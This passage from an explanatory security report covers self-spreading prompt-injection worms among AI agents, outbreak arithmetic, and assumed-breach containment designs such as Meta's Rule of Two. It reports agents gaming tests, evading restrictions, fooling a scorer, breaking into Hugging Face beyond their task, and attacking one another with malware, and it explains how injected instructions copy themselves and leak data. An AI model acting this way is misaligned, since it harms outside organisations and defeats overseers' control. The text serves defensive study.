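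None of these tests measures whether a real attacker reuses destinations, accounts or sequences of tool calls. They count successes in scenarios the testers set, so any repetition partly reflects the testers' choices. The decoy servers that Elzer and colleagues ran offer a little evidence from outside the laboratory, since one address kept coming back. But nobody was blocking that address, so whoever used it had no reason to change it.

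Better evidence would come from the logs of agents in everyday use. For each failed attempt, the logs would need to record the wording, the source, the destination and the tool call the agent tried to make. Investigators could then link the attempts from one attacker and see what stayed the same after the defender began blocking them. Lockheed Martin's analysts could do this in 2009 because they kept the emails they had stopped. A company whose agent ignores a malicious instruction may have no record of the attempt.

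## Attacks that spread from agent to agent

The intrusion kill chain describes one intruder attacking one organisation. But a malicious instruction can make an AI agent pass the instruction on to other agents, so each victim becomes a source of further attacks that nobody has to direct. The kill chain has no stage for this spread because Lockheed Martin's analysts left out self-copying programs.

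### How an instruction copies itself

Suppose an assistant reads its owner's email and writes replies. An attacker sends an email telling the assistant to do something harmful and to copy these instructions into whatever it writes. If the assistant complies, its reply carries the instructions to a second person, whose own assistant may do the same. Every email after the attacker's first comes from a real colleague or customer, so a filter that trusts known senders would let it through.

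Agents that share a folder can pass on the instruction without being in contact. One agent writes it into a document, and every agent that later opens the document reads it. Code repositories carry the same risk because coding agents read and change project files, which other developers then download.

To spread by email, the attack must complete a short chain of steps: the next assistant has to load the message into its context, follow the instruction, and copy it well enough for it to work again. If these steps have a 50%, 20% and 60% chance of success, each email has a 6% chance of producing another assistant that can spread the attack.

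In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* described an attack that spreads from agent to agent. In a mock email program, a model followed an instruction in a message and forwarded it to all its user's contacts. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a fuller version called Morris II, after an internet worm from 1988.

*LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, on Schneier on Security, quotes Nassi's explanation of how the worm works. The attacker's email enters the document store of an assistant that uses retrieval. When the assistant later retrieves the email to answer a query, the model puts private data from other emails into its reply. The reply also contains the attacker's instruction, so it infects the recipient's document store when it arrives. The same message therefore steals data and spreads the worm, although the promptware kill chain lists these as two stages.

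The researchers tested Morris II on 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, in one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. People call such attacks "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to open anything, but the assistant must still store, retrieve and process the message automatically. An assistant that retrieved only messages its user had picked would interrupt that sequence.

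Other researchers spread attacks through different channels. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes Lee and Tiwari's "prompt infection" attack, which passed malicious instructions directly between agents that worked together. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs, and started the attack with one manipulated image in one agent's memory. If every compromised agent converts a new partner in each round, the number of compromised agents doubles each round and passes a million after 20. Growth this fast is only possible when nearly all the agents are vulnerable to the same image.

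Coding agents differ more from each other, so *AgentHopper*, a 2025 project on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, used a single injected text with separate conditional instructions for different agents. It relied on flaws that let an attacker run code, which the vendors had fixed before he published. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that on December 16, 2025, OpenAI patched ZombieAgent, an attack that spreads like a worm through the email and storage services connected to ChatGPT. Patches help much less when an attack needs only permission to send messages and a model that follows instructions.

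### Surviving more than one hop

An instruction that passes from one agent to another may still lose its effect at the next. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested a worm in private networks, on an agent framework in real use. One of the worm's routes succeeded 82% of the time across all the models tested, and the worm spread up to five hops. It weakened mainly because agents lost part of the meaning when they passed the instruction on as text. The framework's sandbox, which limits what an agent can access, stopped the attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations the researchers examined used effective controls.

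*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spread between several agent frameworks with no human action. It travelled in files that agents save and later load automatically. Training a model to rank its developer's instructions above others reduces confusion about whom to obey, but doesn't deal with an instruction that the agent reloads from its own files.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to persuade other agents to adopt them. To learn what helps such instructions spread, the researchers, some of them at Anthropic, used an automated process that repeatedly reworded the instructions and kept the versions that spread best.

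In the first set-up, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one had instructions to spread an ideology. The belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless causes, such as the welfare of whales, spread more widely. When the first agent could contact only one other agent, the idea usually failed to spread from that agent to the rest.

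In the second set-up, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their context, so an instruction could survive only in their files. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested four unwanted actions, from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting the user's files. The table shows what happened when an infected agent met a clean one.

| Where the infected agent kept the instruction | Clean agent became infected | Infected agent failed to pass it on | Clean agent didn't adopt it |
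|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by the researchers in the first agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| In a file that the software loads at every start | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| In some other file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent that saved the instruction in an ordinary file usually ignored or overlooked it in the next session. Persistence therefore helps a worm mainly by keeping each victim infectious.

Ideologies tended to change as agents put them into their own words. In one chain, an argument for American dominance had become a note about the agents' dependence on their Linux computers by the later hops. It still spread but no longer served its original purpose. Most of the versions that kept their meaning included an instruction to copy the text exactly. This helps defenders a little, because a worm that depends on exact copying leaves the same text at every victim, and defenders can search for that text.

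The most effective defence the researchers tested also required the fewest resources. A paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas made them almost completely immune, even when the researchers evolved new instructions to defeat it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the instruction. But the attacker was fairly simple and used no advanced injection methods, so the warning still needs testing against a stronger attacker.

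A language model can also drive a more traditional worm. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), the model looked for flaws in ordinary computers and worked out how to attack each machine. In seven-day runs on a closed virtual network, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines and produced up to seven generations of copies. When it took over a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installed its own model there to guide copies on weaker machines. The worm needed no human operator or outside AI service, so a defender could not stop it by cutting a connection to either.

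### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, *R*. For agents, it is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. In the simplest model,

*R* = *c* × *p*,

where *c* is the number of other agents it contacts before someone cleans it up, and *p* is the chance that each contact succeeds.

With 20 contacts and a 4% chance of success, *R* is 0.8. The first agent compromises 0.8 others on average, those compromise 0.64, and so on. The expected total, including the first agent, is

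1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

If the chance rises to 6%, *R* is 1.2 and the average number of new victims grows with each generation. Many outbreaks still die out early by luck, since the first agent may compromise nobody. If the number of agents that each one compromises follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent and individually unlikely events, the probability *s* of a large outbreak satisfies

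*s* = 1 − e<sup>−1.2*s*</sup>.

The solution is about 31%, which is the chance that one compromised agent starts a lasting chain of infections. If the attacker starts with ten, the chance rises to 98%, because only one of them has to succeed. *R* alone does not determine how fast the attack spreads. At an *R* of 1.2, the number of new victims doubles about every four generations, which could take minutes if agents answer messages at once, or weeks if they wait for their users.

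These figures assume that all agents have the same number of contacts and chance of being compromised, that the outcomes are independent, and that few of the contacts are already compromised. Real networks break all these assumptions. Suppose half the agents have 38 contacts and half have two, so the average is still 20. The agents with 38 contacts also receive more messages, so they make up about 95% of the agents the attack reaches. The average compromised agent then has about 36 contacts, and a 4% chance of success gives an *R* of about 1.4 instead of 0.8.

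Differences between models also affect how an attack spreads. A 4% average could mean that one agent in ten runs a model on which the attack works 40% of the time, while it never works on the others. If the vulnerable agents are scattered evenly, *R* is still 0.8. But in a company where every agent runs the vulnerable model and contacts only other agents in the company, *R* is 8.

The threshold changes how a defender should judge a filter. A filter that reduces *p* from 6% to 4% lowers *R* from 1.2 to 0.8, so an outbreak that could have grown through the whole network reaches five agents on average. Cutting the number of contacts from 20 to 13 would have about the same effect. Judged as a single stage in a kill chain, the same filter looks poor because it stops only a third of the infections that would otherwise succeed.

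To stop an outbreak from growing, a filter has to block more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections, or 17% when *R* is 1.2. If each assistant sent 20 messages to new recipients and a fifth of them succeeded, as in the Morris II test, *R* would be 4 and the filter would have to block 75%. A defender who instead makes randomly chosen agents fully immune, and leaves the rest unprotected, has to immunize the same share of agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate that an instruction tends to spread exponentially when each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the success rate. At the 55% rate in their table, two meetings per agent would be enough, though many of their agents had no other work to distract them.

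The kill chain doesn't show this threshold because it follows one attack on one target. It can help a defender estimate *p*, but it doesn't include the number of contacts.

A filter that stops an epidemic doesn't necessarily protect any particular agent. At an *R* of 0.8, a compromised agent with access to the payroll can still do serious damage, and an attacker who compromises a thousand agents directly would end up with about 5,000 in total if the network is large enough.

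### Looking for outbreaks outside the laboratory

Nobody seems to have reported a large outbreak of a self-copying prompt among agents in ordinary use. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had found such prompts, but only in simulations (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, describes three examples. In one, an email led an assistant to write its reply in Spanish and quote the whole email, including that instruction. In another, an agent deleted a report and copied the attack into a file. In the third, the attack led an agent through a series of Slack messages before the agent forwarded it.

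OpenAI had explicitly told its attacker to make an injection repeat itself, so these examples show that the method works, but they don't show that such prompts arise by themselves. The company now includes them in training and expects its future models to resist them better.

Moltbook, a social network that had tens of thousands of AI agents at its peak, would be a natural place for an outbreak. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to start one there, but no evidence that any spread very successfully. They also built a local copy of the site, where their usual method failed to produce an instruction that worked. Agents treated posts as less trustworthy than direct messages, unrelated posts diluted the effect, and any reposts were too weak to infect other agents. They got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only when the agent also ran a script that overwrote its instruction file.

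But agents have influenced each other on the public internet without any self-copying text. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation, reports that two researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a small German-language wiki for programmers. OpenAI's agents had used the wiki to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting around the company's restrictions. When administrators began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, one agent directed others to a page whose name began with "ZZZ".

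### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They had found each other through another improvised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the board and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

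OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some searched the server from which all the agents installed software. They noticed traces of other agents there and found that they could leave messages in the names of directories.

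One agent asked for help on the main board on the evening of July 8. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents had taken part by July 13. They soon worked out how to generate the secret strings, but they wrongly believed OpenAI was using an automated scorer that would read their records and reject strings obtained by cheating. Much of their joint work went into finding a way to fool this scorer.

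The attack grew out of that work. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it made one of the company's servers reveal private files. Another agent posted a way to repeat this, and hundreds of agents then switched to the attack. By the afternoon, one was running its own code on a Hugging Face server, and the agents then moved through the company's systems. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

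METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work, and 21 wanted to help the group. The categories overlap, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

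For Hugging Face, this was an attack from outside, and the kill chain describes it fairly well. The attackers looked for useful datasets, obtained logins, exploited a flaw, ran code and spread. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, although many of the attackers had already stopped the day before, for reasons METR couldn't determine.

In the OpenAI case, the first stage is hard to identify because no outsider had broken into the company's systems or sent its agents a malicious instruction. The sequence might begin with the first message, the discovery of the shared server or the impossible tasks. If it begins with the tasks, the test's developers introduced the cause by accident.

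OpenAI had already tried something close to a block. An earlier group of agents had communicated through the same kind of server and gained administrator access to it. On July 6 the company switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the agents' messages, and worked to fix the flaw that had given them administrator access. It allowed experiments to restart on July 7, and by the following afternoon new agents were exchanging messages again. Deleting every copy of a worm ends the outbreak, but the new agents could start communicating without any surviving messages because they still had impossible tasks and a shared server.

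The incident also differs from prompt injection because the agents went looking for the messages, and the agents that wrote them were trying to solve the same problem. A filter for disguised instructions would not have removed the agents' reason for joining. There is some overlap, though, because some agents gave others orders and pressed them to sacrifice their own chance of passing. METR notes that agents may have taken these messages as instructions, and one researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

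The simple formula for *R* does not fit well either. Agents found the board for themselves, and one post could reach hundreds of them, so there was no fixed number of separate contacts.

Agents can also attack each other without an outside attacker. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026. In that test, three copies of the same Claude model had conflicting goals for rewriting a shared program, and they used self-replicating malware against one another. Each agent was both an intruder and a victim, which a diagram with one intruder and one victim cannot show.

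### Lateral movement as an answer

The 2011 kill chain includes spread in its last stage, and the promptware chain makes it a separate stage. An analyst can also draw a separate chain for each agent, where the message copied at the end of one chain becomes the delivery stage of the next. For a self-copying email, this describes each infection accurately and shows where a defender could interrupt it.

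The answer fits the Hugging Face incident less well. "Lateral movement" describes how the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems, but not how 700 of them came to take part, since nobody had to compromise them first.

It also leaves a problem with worms that cross between organisations. Each organisation sees a chain that starts with an email from a known contact and ends with its own loss. If a company blocks the theft of its data but lets its assistant send replies that contain the worm's instruction, it has broken its own chain, but the worm spreads as fast as before. A filter on outgoing messages would reduce *R*, but it would mostly benefit the people who receive the company's email, so a company that plans its defences around its own chain has little reason to pay for one.

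## Assumed breach: designing for an agent that is already compromised

A company can't keep every malicious instruction away from its AI agents, because one may arrive in an ordinary email from a colleague, but it can limit in advance the harm an agent could do after following one. This design rule is called assumed breach because it treats some part of the system as already compromised. It is about as old as the intrusion kill chain, and its supporters disagreed with Lockheed Martin's analysts about where defence should begin.

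### Networks without a trusted inside

Kindervag (2010), an analyst at the research company Forrester, objected in *No More Chewy Centers* to the old ideal of a network like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre. He argued that an attacker who got through the shell could reach everything inside. His main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Criminals offered Cummings $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up let his accomplices keep downloading reports until 2002, when a customer of one bureau noticed. They stole about 30,000 identities.

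Kindervag proposed a model he called zero trust, in which a company treats all network traffic as untrusted, even traffic from inside. The company secures every connection, inspects and logs the traffic, and gives each person only the access their job requires, a principle known as least privilege. Cummings evidently still had access after his job ended, the kind of failure least privilege is meant to prevent.

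That December, Debora Plunkett of the US National Security Agency (NSA) told a security forum that the government had to design its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". She also expected the most sophisticated intruders to go unnoticed, according to Fox News. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, thought this assumption was hardly new, because good layered security had always allowed for breaches.

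Microsoft runs regular exercises based on this assumption. *Red Teaming*, a Microsoft post from November 2014, describes employees attacking the company's own cloud services to test how well the company detects and handles a breach. John Walton, who managed security for Office 365, gave more detail in a talk covered by iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*. A red team breaks in, and a blue team tries to find and remove it without knowing whether the intruder is a colleague or a real attacker. If the blue team takes too long, the red team triggers the response itself. Afterwards, Walton compares what the red team attacked with what the blue team found, and fixes the gaps.

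Zero trust reached US government guidance in 2020, when the standards institute NIST published *Zero Trust Architecture*. In it, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) describe how to control access on "a network viewed as compromised". A policy engine decides whether to allow each request for a file or service, and a separate enforcement point opens or refuses the connection. They compare an ordinary network to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint can wander around the departure area. Under zero trust, the checkpoint moves as close as possible to each resource, and permission to use one resource doesn't give access to another.

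### The argument over when to respond

Hutchins and colleagues criticised conventional incident response for assuming that the response should come after a compromise. They called the belief that defenders are at a natural disadvantage a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A team that starts only after the exploit has run will always be late, so they wanted to detect and block attacks at earlier stages. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, instead suggested that companies consider spending more, relative to prevention, on detecting and responding to breaches of their most valuable systems.

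Plunkett and the Lockheed analysts both worried about patient, well-funded intruders. Plunkett thought the best of them would go unseen, while the analysts thought their repeated attempts would give them away. Each could be right about different intruders. A company can't tell from its own records which kind it faces, because an unnoticed intruder isn't recorded as an intruder.

In practice, the two approaches differed mostly in their priorities. Lockheed's table of defences includes entries for the last stage of an intrusion, such as audit logs and decoys. Microsoft (2019) still lists patching, anti-malware software and staff training among its protections, and says it assumes a breach despite its confidence in them. The company also used the chain to organise an attack that it expected to succeed. Walton described his red team's work as a "kill-chain process" of finding a way in, planting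 backdoors and collecting passwords.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the period between the start of an intrusion and its detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the company's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs under false identities.

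These figures support the premise of assumed breach, since in half the cases the intruder spent two weeks or more inside. They don't show how often prevention fails, because Mandiant's sample excludes blocked attempts and undetected intruders. The longer median also doesn't show that defenders got worse, because Mandiant attributes it largely to long-running espionage cases. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups it observed.

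A short dwell time can also mean that the attacker revealed the breach, for example with a ransom note, before the defender detected it. In 14% of all the investigations, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the victim first learned of the breach from the attacker.

Intrusions using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, but companies commonly keep their logs for only 90 days. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that such a company can't see how the intruder got in. That rules out the backward reconstruction that the Lockheed method depends on. Other intrusions move too fast for a person to intervene. Some criminals break in and hand the access to a second group, and the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

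A hijacked agent may read private emails and send them out within a few steps, so a team that noticed within an hour would still be too late. Finding and removing the intruder, which Microsoft practises in its exercises, is more useful against a poisoned memory that lasts for weeks. For quick attacks, limits on what the agent can do have to be in place before the malicious instruction arrives.

### Why developers should expect injections to work

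NVIDIA gives developers the guiding principle "Assume prompt injection". It points out that a model often can't cause harm by itself, because other software has to act on its output. Developers can therefore still prevent harm after a successful injection by controlling which tools the model can use and where its output goes.

David C thinks comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a complete fix. They may buy a product that promises to stop prompt injection and assume the problem is solved. He advises them to work out the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools, and to reduce that harm. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be better off not using a language model for the job. SQL injection became known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on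 databases without protecting them. He fears that companies are repeating this mistake with AI.

He prefers deterministic safeguards, which ordinary software enforces by always applying the same rule. Attackers who keep trying will probably get past a defence that works 99% of the time, but they can't make an agent send a payment if it has no way to do so, however many times they try.

Zero trust needs some adjustment for agents. Much of it checks who is making a request, and a hijacked agent would pass because it is still the company's own agent with a valid login, even though its instructions now come from someone else. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) therefore separates the ability to reach a system from permission to take a particular action there. It recommends limiting an agent's authority to its current task, and says the controls must work even when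 the agent is mistaken or misaligned.

This last requirement covers cases with no outside attacker, such as the Hugging Face break-in a month before the guide came out. A limit on which outside systems OpenAI's test agents could reach would have applied no matter how that attack began.

### Ways to contain an agent

Least privilege for an agent can start with how it logs in. OpenAI describes an arrangement in which giving the agent a task creates a token that records the task's purpose and scope. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a specific resource and action. The credentials can stay outside the model's context window, so an injected instruction can't get the model to reveal them.

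David C passes on a stricter rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that has read an email from a stranger can do only what its owner would let that stranger do. The rule is easy to remember, but it would make an email assistant less useful. After opening one piece of spam, the assistant could no longer search its user's inbox unless it started again with a clean context.

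Another approach is to keep untrusted text apart from confidential text. In NVIDIA's example of a malicious forum post, the model had the post and some confidential documents in the same context. If the application had processed them in two separate calls to the model, the call that read the post would have had nothing confidential to leak. If the user needs one answer based on both, a third call could combine the two results, but the attacker's instruction may survive in the result from the post and reach the confidential material. The application could reduce this risk by passing on only a date or a number from the forum, but then it couldn't use the rest of the discussion.

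A fixed plan restricts the agent's actions instead. Suppose a user asks the agent to add a supplier's delivery date to the calendar. Before it opens any email, the agent plans two steps, a search of the inbox and a new calendar entry. A malicious email can't add a third step that sends something out, although it can still supply a false date. The delayed instructions that Schneier and colleagues describe can also bypass such a plan.

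Fixed plans also take away much of an agent's ability to adapt to what it finds, which is what makes it useful. Nobody can fully plan how to "sort out whatever this customer needs" before reading the customer's email. Researchers are looking for designs that preserve more of this ability. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, with one of the first major publications, in 2025, on preventing injection through a system's design. NVIDIA mentions their system, CaMeL, among ways to train a model to resist injections, which is misleading because CaMeL puts its protection in the software around the model.

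Developers can also require a person's approval before the agent does anything consequential. To find where approval is needed, OpenAI suggests looking for the most serious outcome an agent can complete before someone or something else makes an independent decision. Approval may still come too late. If an agent reads a customer's records and drafts a reply, a person who reviews only the reply can't stop the agent from disclosing the records by some other permitted route.

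Limits on memory prevent one bad session from affecting later ones. NVIDIA recommends checking text before the agent saves it and letting users see and delete what the agent remembers. OpenAI advises developers to isolate and review stored context so that it can't redirect a sensitive action without anyone noticing. For instance, a company might give each customer's case its own memory so that a malicious note in one case never reaches another.

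### An email agent with one permission missing

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns several of these ideas into one test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

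The rule extends Willison's three requirements for data theft, because property C also includes changes such as deleting a file. If an agent needs all three properties at once, the rule requires human approval or another reliable check.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads incoming email from anyone, searches the user's old messages and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email with instructions to collect private messages and forward them. The table shows what could still happen if the assistant's developer removed one permission. In the last version, the assistant can write drafts, but only the user can send them.

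| Outcome | Reads only known senders | Can't read private mail | Can't send anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email hijacks the assistant | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| The assistant sends private mail to the attacker | Possible through a compromised contact | Impossible | Impossible |
| It sends phishing messages to other people | Possible through a compromised contact | Possible | Impossible |
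| It passes the attack to another assistant | Possible through a compromised contact | Possible | Impossible |
| It gives the user a false summary | Possible through a compromised contact | Possible | Possible |

An assistant that can't send messages can't cause three of the five outcomes on its own, even if every injection succeeds. The user can still cause any of the three by sending a malicious draft without reading it. This restriction is probably also the least inconvenient for most users. They have to press a button to send each reply, whereas an assistant that ignores unknown senders can't help with enquiries from new customers, and one without access to old messages can't draw on earlier conversations.

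Meta is too optimistic about some of the variations. It suggests the assistant could safely read messages from trustworthy senders such as close friends, but worms like Morris II arrive from people the user knows. Meta would also let the assistant send messages to trusted recipients without approval. This would stop private mail from going straight to the attacker but let a worm spread among colleagues. Meta also says an injection would have no meaningful impact on an assistant without sensitive data, but such an assistant could still send spam in its user's name. Meta acknowledges elsewhere that the rule isn't enough to protect against spam.

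The results in the last column also depend on closing every route out, and some routes don't look like communication. In NVIDIA's forum example, the user's browser sent the data out, so removing the assistant's "send" tool would not be enough. The developer would also have to remove untrusted addresses from the assistant's answers or stop the browser from loading them. OpenAI also left a route open between agents it meant to isolate from each other, and they used a shared server for installing software to exchange messages.

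Memory creates another gap, because the Rule of Two applies to one session at a time. In one session, an assistant without access to private data might read a malicious web page and save a note about it. In the next, it might be able to access private data and send email, but not read anything from outside. Each session appears to satisfy the rule. But if the assistant loads the note, the second session contains untrusted input and has all three properties. The developer must treat the note as untrusted for as long as it exists, which requires a record of where its contents came from.

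Meta allows an agent to change its permissions within a session. An agent can research something on the internet and then switch to internal systems if the software first disables the agent's outside communication. The switch has to be one-way, because the context still contains whatever the agent read online.

### What the limits cost

Neither Meta nor NVIDIA gives figures for how many attacks its recommendations stop or how many ordinary tasks they block. Meta says that following its rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risk, but it bases this claim on the design, not on test results. Experiments on other systems, such as the AgentWorm sandbox and the filters in Anthropic's auto mode, give some support for containment. To judge whether such restrictions are worth having, a company would need to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without them, and count both failed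 tasks and successful attacks.

The argument from design is also weaker where the system relies on a person's approval instead of withholding a permission from the agent. A person may miss something, so approval only makes an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose an injection makes the agent attempt a harmful action 5% of the time, and a careful user refuses nine out of ten such actions. Each injection then succeeds 0.5% of the time, and the attacker needs about 140 independent injections for an even chance of at least one success. If a tired user refuses only three in ten, the attacker needs about 20.

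Most users will get tired if the agent asks often enough, because nearly all its requests will be harmless. Meta accepts that its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. Target's security team had the same problem with its alerts in 2013. A developer can reduce the number of requests by having the agent ask only about actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and messages to new recipients, but this lets smaller harms through.

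Some jobs need all three properties and can't easily stop for approval. Meta gives the example of an agent that works in the background, where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that other AI systems, such as "oversight agents", will eventually be able to give the approval instead. But an oversight agent is also a language model, so if it reads the attacker's text, the attacker may be able to fool both agents. Until oversight agents are reliable, David C's advice not to use a language model for some jobs may be safest, though a company may find it hard to accept if its competitors are using one.

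Broad access also makes permissions harder to define. Meta describes a coding agent that can change parts of an organisation's live systems, and proposes keeping it safe by filtering everything it reads by who wrote it. This requires a reliable record of each file's author, and it assumes that approved authors never copy in text from elsewhere, though programmers routinely do.

### Harm within permitted actions

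Containment works least well when the agent can do harm with the permissions it needs for its job. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent can't continue its work without the subscription, so it tries to renew it. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the agent's limit, but renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

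This example involves no attacker, but one could exploit the same weakness with a convincing invoice for a service the company never received. Suwansathit and colleagues described this kind of problem in OpenClaw, where the agent's command looks like an ordinary tool call to the control that checks it. A spending limit caps the loss from each payment, but an attacker who knows the limit can send several invoices below it.

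OpenAI's answer is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for any new commitment. For invoices, ordinary software can do much of the checking by refusing any payment that has no matching purchase order, however persuasive the invoice is. Other tasks have no such record to check against. If a user asks an agent to "keep the project moving", a rule can't easily determine whether hiring a contractor is part of the task, so a person has to decide.

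Limiting what a compromised agent can do doesn't prevent all harm. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the repository contains instructions to install unapproved software and turn off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent can propose code but can't deploy it. The attacker may still waste the agent's time or get it to propose a harmful change that a human reviewer has to catch.

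### Using the chain after the breach

Schneier and colleagues also expect some injections to get through. They criticise the belief that an accurate enough classifier could solve the problem, and want defences at every stage of the promptware chain, not only at injection. A developer can combine the two approaches by assuming the attacker has completed the first stage, then using the rest of the chain to look for what the attacker would need next.

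An attacker can persist in the email assistant only if the assistant has permission to write to memory, or if a malicious message stays where the assistant will read it again. Command and control requires a way for the assistant to fetch new instructions, and lateral movement requires a way for it to pass text to another agent. The developer can ask whether the assistant needs each of these abilities for its work. Since attackers can skip stages, it makes sense to start with the ability that the most serious harm depends on.

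Assuming a breach means setting the probability of blocking entry to zero in the formula for an attack's chance of success. Removing a permission that a particular harm requires sets another blocking probability to one, so the attack's chance of causing that harm is zero, whatever happens at the other stages. A single block therefore has the effect that Hutchins and colleagues claimed for it, as long as it has no gaps and the attacker doesn't want something else that the agent can still do.

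Removing a permission can also help detect attacks. David C expects attackers to need several tries to perfect an attack, so failed tool calls could reveal one in its early stages. If an assistant that can only write drafts tries to send an email, the software can refuse and raise an alert. The security team can then trace the alert to the message that caused it and search other inboxes for the same message, much as Lockheed's analysts did with the emails they blocked. Some alerts will be false, because agents also make mistakes on their own. The team will also need logs of what the assistant read, and those logs may contain the private emails the team is trying to protect.
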